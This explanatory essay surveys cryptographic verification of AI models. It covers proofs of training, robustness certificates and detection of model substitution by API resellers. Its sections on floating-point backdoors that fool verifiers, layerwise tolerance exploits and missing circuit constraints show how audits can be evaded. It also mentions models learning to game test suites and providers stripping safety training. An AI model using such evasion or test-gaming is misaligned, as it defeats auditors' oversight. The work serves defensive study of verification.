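Bell and colleagues cut the time for a similar task, logistic regression on handwritten digits, from about 100 hours to 3 hours on a laptop. They use the fact that this kind of model has a bowl-shaped loss, with a single lowest point. Finding the lowest point takes many passes over the data, but checking that a point is close to it takes only one gradient per record. If the slope at that point is at most g and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ everywhere, the point is within g/μ of the lowest point. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature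 of 0.5, for example, the distance is at most 0.02.

The method also adds a penalty term that makes the bowl-shaped loss steeper, so that changing one record moves the lowest point only slightly, and noise can hide the movement. The developer repeats this in phases, each with half as many records as the one before, so the verifier checks only about n gradients for n records. The proof checks a property of each point and then checks the noise, without following the path by which the developer found the point, so it takes less computation than proving the whole run. The method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped.

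The guarantee also depends on the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the developer chooses this data in Confidential-DPproof. If one patient's data appears in 50 records, the privacy loss ε for that patient can be 50 times as large. The paper suggests having individuals sign their own records and requiring the developer to prove that each signature is valid.

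*PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that differential privacy, which adds noise during training, makes models less useful when developers apply it at scale. The method guarantees only privacy, so a privately trained controller can still be unstable. No known theorem gives a comparable guarantee that a training method will produce a model that refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth.

### Why a true property may have no usable certificate

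A developer that has just trained a model has the data and the values computed at every step, which is everything a training proof needs. This record, called the trace, is the witness. It may be enormous, but it exists for every finished run, and its length is proportional to the computation the run took.

A property that covers every input has no such ready-made witness. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Every known method that solves all problems of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

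The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The inputs a and b represent A and B, and each ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The condition "A or B" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b), which is zero if either input is 1. The condition "not A or B" becomes ReLU(a − b). The network adds up the neurons for all the conditions, plus each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which for a is a − ReLU(2a − 1).

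The output is 0 at any solution to the puzzle, and at least 1 everywhere if the puzzle has no solution. When there is no solution, rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives a point where some condition fails, so that condition's neuron equals 1. Moving back to the original inputs can lower that neuron's value by at most the total distance moved, and the distance terms add that same amount to the output.

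For example, no values of A and B satisfy all of "A or B", "not A or B", "A or not B" and "not A or not B". At a = b = 0.5, all four neurons are zero, but the two distances add up to 1. If we drop the last condition, a = b = 1 is a solution and gives an output of 0. So the statement "the output is at least 0.5 for every input" is true exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable. A puzzle with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to rule out.

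A single bad input disproves a property, but proving it requires a certificate that no bad input exists. Most complexity theorists believe that for some problems of this kind, every such certificate is too long to write down, and even a short one may be impossible to find in practice. These limits describe the worst case, but the verification method CROWN certifies many small networks in under a second. In theory, a model can also contain hidden weaknesses that nobody can feasibly find, even by inspecting its weights.

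| | Training proof | Property proof over a region |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The weights came from this procedure and data | The weights satisfy this formula |
| Secret data besides the weights | The trace of the run | A certificate |
| If the statement is true | The witness exists, provided the developer kept its records | The developer may be unable to find a certificate |
| What makes it expensive | A large model and many training steps | A large model and a difficult property |
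| When the developer can make it | During the run, or later from stored records | At any time after fixing the weights |

### Proofs of training so far

A training proof has to cover three parts of each training step. In the forward pass, the model computes its outputs. The backward pass, also called backpropagation, works out how changing each weight would change the error. The training algorithm then updates the weights.

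In 2023, *zkDL* generated proofs of training updates for an 8-layer network with over 10 million parameters, taking less than a second per update on batches of 64 images. At one second each, proving 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours.

Its main idea concerns ReLU, which affects both passes. For a weighted sum Z, the developer commits to the absolute value Z′ and to a sign S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof then has to establish three equations:

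- Z = (2S − 1)·Z′, which restores the weighted sum.
- A = S·Z′, which gives the neuron's activation.
- G_Z = S·G_A, which passes the error signal G back through the neuron.

For Z = −3, Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the activation and the returned error signal are both zero. The verifier combines the three equations into one by multiplying them by 1, r and r² for a random r. Since the developer has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proof no longer has to follow the order of training. It can stack the same operation from many layers and training steps and check them together.

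Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, although verification took 0.13 seconds.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), renamed VeriLoRA in 2026, moved on to language models. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving each large weight matrix W unchanged and adding the product of two thin matrices to it. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold a total of 65,536. VeriLoRA proves that the forward pass, backward pass and updates were computed correctly for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds at the largest size, so 1,000 steps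 would take about three days.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, has "proof of training" in its name but does not prove training. It proves the loss of a committed checkpoint on texts that the auditor picks afterwards, so it is a test-score proof like those for language models above. Its design covers the forward pass from the first layer to the loss:

- the lookup of each token's input vector;
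- the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward layers;
- softmax, which turns attention scores into weights;
- normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer;
- activation functions and the additions between layers;
- the output layer and the loss.

Proving a property leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with texts of 512 tokens. They measured the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, so these figures do not come from complete proofs of real models.

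### What a training proof can establish

A complete training proof establishes facts that can't be determined from the finished weights. It shows which data the developer used, because every batch must come from the committed dataset. A publisher could learn, for instance, that its books were not in that dataset. The proof shows how much computation the run took, because the statement being proved includes the number of steps and the operations in each step. It can also show that the developer left out a phase, such as fine-tuning on military documents, because it covers every step from the starting weights to the final ones.

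These answers apply only to the declared run. If a larger model wrote part of the training data, the count excludes the computation used for the larger model, and the new model may have learned some of the larger model's behaviour from that data.

### A blueprint for frontier training

The largest AI models cost far more to train than any model in these experiments. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or about $50 trillion for a $100 million run. They also expected the proofs to reveal the model's architecture.

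In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this assessment of existing systems but argue that a different design could avoid the problem. They estimate that their design, which nobody has built, would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and could reach a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months.

The design relies on Merkle trees. To commit to a long list, the developer hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. A list of a billion entries takes 30 levels of pairing, so the developer can show that an entry is in the committed list by supplying 30 hashes.

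Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes roots for six sets of values per layer at every step. An independent device on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic. Without this device, the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

The developer then makes three kinds of proof:

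1. The genesis proof covers the start of the run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them from the committed starting weights.
2. Step proofs check the run at random. The auditor picks a step, a set of values and some entries within it. The developer repeats that part of the computation on its own hardware and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed values. Where the values also travelled between machines, they must match the recorded traffic.
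3. Running limits apply to the whole run. The developer declares a maximum in advance, for example for the total number of operations, and each step proof adds the latest step to a counter and checks that the total is still below the maximum.

The counter uses a simple formula, F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step ≤ F_max, which takes almost no computation to check. Similar limits can cover the type of training or the share of the data that a public classifier flags. A limit on the model's behaviour would also need a property proof.

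### Checking floating-point numbers directly

The earlier systems replace floating-point numbers with integers before proving anything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable for training, because the auditor wants to know what the hardware actually did. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can lead to a noticeably different model.

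The proposed system therefore splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all integers, and proves that the hardware multiplied, added and rounded them correctly. This takes an estimated 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

The change rules out the random check that tests a whole matrix product at once. That check rearranges the additions, so with rounding it would reject even correct results. The blueprint has to check individual entries instead, which brings back the serious weakness of checking randomly chosen equations from a list.

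### What the samples can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose 4,605 random samples for each set of values. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the samples all miss them with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. For smaller changes, the chance of detection falls quickly:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples catch one | Samples needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
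| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | About 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | About 4.6 million |

The estimates use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, in which each feed-forward weight matrix has about 870 million entries. If a developer changed 870 entries in one matrix in one step, the samples would miss the change 99.5% of the time.

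The auditor also has to pick the right steps to check. If 1% of the steps are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has about a 0.004% chance of missing all of them. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the auditor has a 1% chance of finding it. One false step is enough to replace all the weights with weights trained elsewhere, and every later step would then be correct.

An auditor could make it harder to replace all the weights undetected by checking a few gradients and updated weights at every step, because a replacement would change almost every entry. These checks require old weights, and one copy takes up 810 GB, so keeping 100,000 copies would take 81 million GB. The blueprint stores only the last 100 copies and would recompute older ones from saved checkpoints.

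Claims about total computation are easier to check, because a developer can't hide a large amount of extra computation in a few entries. If it secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half of the batches contain undeclared data, and seven random checks have an over 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Extra steps would also show up as extra traffic on the cables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

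### Do the estimates hold up?

The factor of 500,000 and the 2 to 10% are overheads for different guarantees. The first is for proving the computation with existing methods, and the second is for recording it so that an auditor can check a small sample. Even with sampling inside each operation, a proof of one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. The blueprint includes only ten such proofs, plus thousands of smaller ones, for about $326,000 in total.

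These proof costs assume 2,048 tokens per step. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which corresponds to roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 150 million per step over 100,000 steps. A proof at the estimated price would therefore cover only a tiny part of a real step, and the auditor would also have to sample within the batch or pay much more.

Most of the 2 to 10% overhead comes from making the hardware add numbers in the same order every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. But larger runs often split single matrix products across several GPUs, and the available methods for fixing the order there reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The researchers expect that new software could avoid most of this loss. Nobody has measured the total overhead at frontier scale. The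 36 months depend on progress with 13 open problems.

They call one of these problems the riskiest, saying that a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with at least a million parameters "has never been demonstrated". Taken literally, this is wrong, because zkDL proved backpropagation for 10 million parameters in 2023, Kaizen did so for a similar number, and VeriLoRA passes error signals back through a model with 13 billion. zkLLMPoT is not a counterexample because it leaves out the backward pass.

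Elsewhere, the blueprint claims more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The older systems don't contradict this, since they all use integers. They show that the backward pass itself isn't an obstacle, but not whether the floating-point checks will take too much computation.

### What the blueprint leaves out

The design covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of texts. It requires a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, so it doesn't cover a mixture of experts such as Llama 4 Maverick. It also can't yet handle reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

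A proof of how a model was pre-trained does not show whether it will refuse dangerous requests, because a model usually learns this later, through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These stages also teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. Two companies could start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, and the same pre-training proof would be valid for both even if one trained its model to refuse requests for weapons and the other trained its model to fulfil them.

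Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with pre-training because it is simpler and every later version of a model depends on it. To cover reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to prove that each training answer came from the committed model with committed random numbers. If a second model scored the answers, the developer would have to prove how that model was trained too. For reinforcement learning, they suggest starting with tasks that have a fixed scoring rule, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

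A proof of how the model was trained would show that the developer applied the scoring rule faithfully. The model might still have learned to write programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

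## What can a valid proof get wrong, and what can it give away?

An accepted proof shows that the committed numbers satisfy a list of equations. Auditors usually want to know something slightly different, such as whether the model on the developer's server is robust. The server may use different arithmetic from the proof, small permitted errors may grow from layer to layer, or a designer may have left out an equation. Even a proof without these faults can help an auditor work out something the developer wanted to hide.

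### Rounding inside the certificate

Proof systems lose precision when they replace real numbers with fixed-point ones, as *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) notes for proofs of a model's output. In a robustness proof, the rounding affects the certificate too. PANDA, which proves runs of CROWN, shows that a quantised certificate passes its checks. Zhong and colleagues say they have not established that passing these checks makes even the quantised network robust. Showing that the floating-point network is robust would take a further argument.

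One reason is that PANDA drops the remainder whenever it changes scale, for both lower and upper bounds. This is safe for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too low. Suppose the earlier weighted sum of 3150, which represents 0.315, is an upper bound. Dropping the remainder turns it into 31, or 0.31, so a neuron with a true value of 0.314 would exceed its upper bound.

Lookup tables add another error because they list a function only at spaced points. The four-point check for sigmoid needs the exact point where the curve has the same slope as the line, but the table may contain only a neighbouring point. If the two points are 0.01 apart, the line can dip below the curve by about 0.000005 and still pass. A certificate has thousands of such steps, and later bounds build on earlier ones.

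Zhong and colleagues measured the combined effect by comparing PANDA's final bounds with those of ordinary CROWN. The table gives the average difference, which they call drift.

| Network | Integer size | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 | 14 bits | 0.03% | 1.66% | 1.83% |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024 | 14 bits | −0.01% | 2.48% | 6.33% |
| Fairness, 8 and 2 neurons | 8 bits | −12.60% | not tested | not tested |

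The other ReLU networks in Zhong and colleagues' main results drifted by at most 0.3%. They say the drift is limited to single-digit percentages, but the fairness network's was larger. That figure comes from a single test with coarser integers, and they expect more bits to reduce the drift.

The researchers tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, so they could not have found the more dangerous mistake, in which PANDA accepts a claim that CROWN rejects. Suppose CROWN's upper bound on a drug dose is 10.5 mg and the agreed limit is 10 mg. If PANDA's bound were 6.33% lower, it would be about 9.8 mg and the model would pass.

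Azkaban, the system that proves runs of DeepZono, handles rounding with interval analysis. It represents each quantity by a lower integer, which is always rounded down, and an upper integer, which is always rounded up. Dividing 3150 by 100, for example, gives 31 and 32. To prove the upper integer, the developer shows that 3150 = 100 × 32 − r for some r between 0 and 99. The interval from 0.31 to 0.32 must contain the true value, 0.315, so rounding can no longer make a false claim pass. But the bounds are looser, so some true claims may fail. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting this method to PANDA, which for now relies on the assumption that the drift from rounding is harmless.

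### A certified network that fails on the server

A certificate can be correct for the network computed in real-number arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a developer can exploit this difference.

The order of additions can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. Just above 2⁵³, 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. If a server starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice, the result is still 2⁵³, but if it adds the two 1s first, the result is 2⁵³ + 2. Slides by Continental (2026), a car-parts company that works with the researchers' university, show how this misleads a verifier. A verifier that adds the 1s first concludes that the sum is exactly 2⁵³ + 2 and misses that the server may compute 2⁵³.

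A neuron that computes such a sum and then subtracts 2⁵³ outputs 0 in one setting and 2 in another, so it can detect where the network is running. Szász and colleagues connected detectors of this kind to a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its answers. They built one detector for numerical precision and three for the order of additions, and inserted each into a network that recognises handwritten digits.

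The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in its normal state and 0.11% when the backdoor was active. In one case, changing the batch size from ten images to one was enough to activate the backdoor on the same GPU with the same software.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations:

| What the detector responds to | Settings in which the backdoor was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
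|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | The precision chosen by the attacker | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version never activated in these eight settings, but another server could add the numbers in the order that triggers it. The verifiers that failed include successors of CROWN and DeepZ, the algorithm behind Azkaban. A zero-knowledge proof based on these verifiers would have the same errors. Quantisation could also remove the detector from the proved network, because a 14-bit scale wide enough for 2⁵³ rounds 1 to zero. The proof would then apply to a network without a working detector, while the server ran a network with one.

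Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no number overflows. The simplest remedy is therefore to serve the integer network that the proof covers, as Sable's server does for language models. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification sound in practice, because its rounding error has a known limit.

For a floating-point server, they think the verifier would need to know the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the server's arithmetic. They suspect that finding the order of additions that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard in general. The Continental slides announce an algorithm that can handle changes in this order.

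### When every layer is almost right

Another way to avoid quantisation is to check the floating-point computation and allow for rounding. The proof would show that each layer's values follow from the previous layer's to within a tolerance δ. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that the final output can be completely wrong even if every layer passes this check.

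Take a ReLU network with 20 layers whose output scores lie between −20 and 20, and a tolerance of 0.001. For each score, Zamir adds two neurons to every hidden layer:

1. In the first layer, the added neurons have incoming weights of zero, so they output 0.
2. In each of the next 18 layers, each added neuron doubles the value of the one before it.
3. The last layer multiplies the two final values by about 0.153, adds one to the score and subtracts the other.

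In an honest run, all the added neurons output zero, so the new network gives exactly the same answers as the original. But a dishonest developer can claim that one of the first added neurons output 0.001. The check allows this, and the developer computes every later layer correctly. After 18 doublings the value is about 262, and the last layer adds 262 × 0.153, or about 40, to the score, raising it from −20 to 20.

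The developer can produce any score in the range for any input by using smaller errors or the neuron that subtracts. The added weights are ordinary in size, and none is larger than 2.

Tests of the network's answers can't reveal the added neurons, because these neurons do nothing in an honest run. A robustness proof wouldn't reveal them either, because CROWN would calculate that each one always outputs zero, and the certificate would be as good as before. Someone who could read the weights might notice neurons with no input, but the auditor can't read the weights. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent kinds of inspection that a certificate does not replace.

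Zamir concludes that designers of proof systems should not assume a network came from an honest developer, even if it has passed an audit.

The problem disappears if the tolerance is zero. The weights and the input then determine every value in the network, so the developer has no errors to choose. Quantised systems work this way when they prove each integer operation exactly. A bit-exact floating-point proof, like the one proposed for frontier training, would also rule out such errors but would take more computation.

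Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, instead keep the tolerance and calculate its effect. Their version of sum-check proves that a sum is approximately equal to a claimed value, and the verifier accepts small differences in each round. They show that the protection against false claims depends on the ratio δ/Δ, where δ is the tolerance and Δ is the error in the prover's initial claim. With a tolerance of 0.001, a prover is much less likely to pass off an error of 10 than one of 0.01.

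Zamir says his result doesn't contradict theirs, because their analysis accounts for how the relaxed checks interact from round to round. But their analysis covers only a single sum, and a network is a long series of sums with activation functions between them, so the auditor still needs a limit on how much later layers can enlarge an error.

A Lipschitz proof about the weights could provide that limit. If no layer enlarges an error by more than 10%, a tolerance of 0.001 in each of 20 layers leaves the output wrong by at most 0.057. If each layer can double an error, the limit is about 1,049, which is useless for scores between −20 and 20. Many real networks might not have a useful limit, since numerical errors can grow exponentially with depth.

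### A missing equation

Soundness applies to the equations in the circuit, whether or not they describe the network correctly. The encoding of ReLU in *zkDL*, which splits a weighted sum Z into its absolute value Z′ and a sign S, shows what can happen if one is missing. Its equations are

Z = (2S − 1)·Z′ and A = S·Z′,

where A is the neuron's activation. The circuit also has to check that S is 0 or 1 and that Z′ is not negative.

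Suppose the designer forgets the check on Z′. For Z = 3, an honest developer uses S = 1 and Z′ = 3, which gives an activation of A = 3. A dishonest one can use S = 0 and Z′ = −3. The first equation still holds, since (−1) × (−3) = 3, but A is now 0. For Z = −3, using S = 1 and Z′ = −3 gives A = −3, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. The developer can choose S freely for every neuron, and the proof is still valid.

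Attackers have forged transactions in deployed zero-knowledge systems by exploiting missing constraints, according to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that circomlib-ml, a public library of circuits for neural networks, omits checks needed for soundness. An auditor who sees only the proof cannot tell that these checks are missing.

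Range checks take up a large part of a circuit, which gives developers a reason to remove some of them. Many are redundant. If one check shows that a number is between 0 and 1,000 and another shows that it is between 0 and 500, the first check is unnecessary.

Removing checks by hand is dangerous because two checks can each be redundant only while the other is present. Xue and colleagues give the example of a circuit that requires x + y = 10, with both x and y between 0 and 10. The range check on x is redundant because it follows from the equation and the range of y, and the check on y is redundant for the same reason. But a circuit without either check accepts x = −5 and y = 15.

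Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes redundant checks automatically. It first works out what the constraints imply about each variable, such as its smallest and largest possible values, and records which constraints support each conclusion. It then goes through the checks one at a time, removing a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything that check enforced. It rejects circular arguments like the one about x and y.

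They tested the tool on 13 circuits from two toolkits, ezkl and zkml. It removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. Individual results varied widely:

| Model | Toolkit | Constraints | Share removed | Original proving time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, a small language model | ezkl | 10.2 million | 24.9% | 4,783 s | 72.8% |
| PTB-LSTM, an older kind of language model | zkml | 76,100 | 48.7% | 29.9 s | 43.7% |
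| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | ezkl | 25.3 million | 22.8% | 9,545 s | 4.1% |

These proof systems arrange a circuit's values in a table and commit to whole columns, so the time saved is not proportional to the number of constraints removed. Removing a check saves much time only if it helps to empty a column or makes a whole lookup argument unnecessary.

An exact solver can find every redundant check, but it took 11.4 hours on a circuit with 116 constraints. The tool produced the same answer in 0.06 seconds. The researchers used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the removals were safe.

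The tool guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. If the original circuit lacks the check on Z′, so does the smaller one. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the original had every necessary check. The circuit is usually public, but nobody can read 25 million constraints by hand. The evidence has to come from the toolkit that generated them, for example a machine-checked proof that its ReLU circuit computes ReLU.

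Cryptographers have shown that some uses of the Fiat–Shamir technique are unsound even when the circuit is complete. Proposed repairs include hashing the whole statement with every message and choosing a hash function that the proved circuit can't compute.

### Hiding the architecture

The proofs discussed so far hide the weights but usually reveal the architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that, for networks that process images, this includes the number and order of the layers, the size of the filters and the connections that skip layers. From these details, a competitor could copy a design that took the developer years to find.

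The simplest way to hide a network's size is to pad it with neurons or layers that have no effect, so the auditor learns only a maximum size. The proof then takes more computation. Going by PANDA's times for ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, disguising a three-layer network as a four-layer one would more than double the proving time.

Other systems keep the architecture secret too. In Guo and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the architecture and proves that it is valid. This extra proof is needed because the auditor normally uses the public architecture to work out which equations to expect. For VGG16, an image classifier, proving 64 outputs together took 30% longer than with a leading system from 2023 that reveals the architecture.

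*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide how a network's matrix operations fit together. The developer first proves the operations one by one. This proof would reveal the structure, so the developer keeps it secret and gives the auditor a second proof that the first is valid. For M operations on n × n matrices, proving time grows in proportion to Mn², while proof size and verification time grow only with the logarithm of Mn.

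A later system, zkSMART, avoids the proof about a proof (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*). It describes the architecture with mostly empty matrices, whose size depends on the number of weight matrices, not the number of weights. Proving time grows at the same rate as in the earlier system, but zkSMART is faster in practice for deep networks. Its designers say it can scale to a billion parameters.

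A model's architecture would be harder to hide in a robustness proof than in a proof of an output, because the number and shape of the steps in CROWN's transcript also depend on the architecture.

### What repeated answers reveal

Zero knowledge protects each proof, but it doesn't limit what someone can learn from the truth of many statements.

Suppose an auditor knows that a model's margin on some input lies between 0 and 10.24, and asks the developer to prove that it is at least 5.12. If the developer can prove this, the auditor next asks about 7.68, and if not, about 2.56. Even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, each response halves the range, whether it is a valid proof or a failure to provide one. After ten responses the range is 0.01 wide, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

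Because CROWN is incomplete, the search may find only the best bound that CROWN can certify, not the true margin. But the developer meant to keep that bound secret too.

Yes-or-no answers about a small secret can reveal it completely. The stability proof for the temperature controller showed that the committed integer was between 21 and 219, which leaves 199 possibilities. Eight more yes-or-no answers can identify it, since 2⁸ is 256.

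A linear model is almost as easy to recover. If its margin is w·x + b, raising one input by 1 changes the margin by that input's weight. For a model with 100 inputs, the auditor needs 101 margins, or 1,010 answers, to find every weight to within about a thousandth of the margin's original range.

Large networks are much better protected, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. The weights of PANDA's largest test networks take up about 41 million bits, so recovering arbitrary weights would take at least 41 million answers. At 226 seconds per proof, that would take one processor core about 290 years. But an auditor may need only a few answers to learn something valuable, such as which inputs most easily fool the model.

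A developer can limit what the answers reveal about a margin by permitting only the same few thresholds for everyone. If those are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the answers show only which of four ranges the margin is in, however many people ask. Limiting the number of questions from each auditor isn't enough, because anyone can check the proofs and auditors can combine their answers.

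## How does a verifier know that the proved model is the one in use?

A property proof is about the weights behind a commitment C and doesn't show which model a server is running. The hospital could prove that those weights are robust and then answer patients with a cheaper, unaudited model, and the proof would still be valid. In one version of this, called fairwashing, a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for customers.

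To close the gap, the developer has to link the answers people receive to weights that open C.

### Model substitution in practice

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise one language model and answer with another, for example one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The substitution saves the provider money, and customers see only the text of the answers.

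Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for model substitution among "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers.

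A fingerprint match is only statistical evidence, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and an endpoint that passes may later serve a different model. Their results are about resellers, not the companies that make the models.

A provider can have motives besides saving money for switching models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri and colleagues point out that a provider might switch to a version without safety training because customers dislike refusals. Removing refusals from an open model with 70 billion parameters can cost less than $200.

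### Proving responses

The most direct remedy is to attach an inference proof to every response. The customer checks that the weights committed to in C produced the answer, and that the audited property proof refers to the same C. Together, the proofs establish that the weights used for this answer have the property. The developer must publish the commitment C publicly, or it could give auditors one commitment and customers another.

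Proving every response is too slow for a large language model, because even a fast system takes over 40 times as long to prove an answer as to generate it. The developer can instead prove a random sample. If 1% of responses come from another model, the chance that 300 independently chosen responses include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The sample size depends on the share of a service's responses that are substituted, not on how many responses it gives, so 300 proofs are enough for a hundred thousand responses a day or a billion. If the share is ten times smaller, the sample must be ten times larger. Random checks therefore work well against a provider that often substitutes another model to save money, but badly against one that does so only for a few chosen customers.

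The calculation also depends on two conditions. First, the developer must commit to each response before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could use the proved model for those and another model for the rest. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the auditor sends prompts like any other user, waits for the responses, and only then reveals who it is and asks for proofs.

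With a system such as Sable, which allows only one correct answer to each prompt, the response is the commitment. Looser checks also need a commitment to values from inside the computation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) objects that SVIP, an earlier scheme, has the provider compute its evidence after serving the answer, so a provider could answer with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only to produce the evidence. Committing to a record of internal features beforehand prevents this, and slows a server by at most 2.1% when it handles 32 requests at once.

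The second condition is that the sample must cover all users and all times of day. If a developer uses a cheaper model only for free accounts, or only at peak hours, an auditor who sends 300 prompts from paid accounts at night will not detect it. To make real traffic available for checking, the developer could publish a Merkle root of all its requests and responses every hour. Each user could confirm that their own conversation is included, and a public random number could then determine which entries to prove.

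### Telling substitution from rounding

Most servers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding differences may prevent an honest server from reproducing its own answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell whether a changed answer comes from a different model or only from rounding.

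One method relies on the random numbers a server uses to pick tokens. Many servers add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed that generated the noise can add the same noise to its own scores. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.02 for "safe" and 5.01 for "secure", but the server chose "secure". Rounding could explain the difference. If the auditor's total for "secure" were 3, the server's choice would be a warning sign. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to identify, almost without error, a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

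The shared seed matters for safety as well as accuracy. Some other checks compare a model's activations on a finished text with values the provider reports. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write the text by any method, run the advertised model over it, and report correct activations. The provider could then pass off a harmful answer from another model as an unlucky random choice by the advertised one, unless the seed is outside its control.

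The auditor needs the weights to run this test, but IMMACULATE is designed for secret weights. The server records the scores from which it chose each token, using about 1 KB per token, and sends a commitment to the record with the response. If the auditor asks, the provider proves how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model gives for the same text when computed in high precision.

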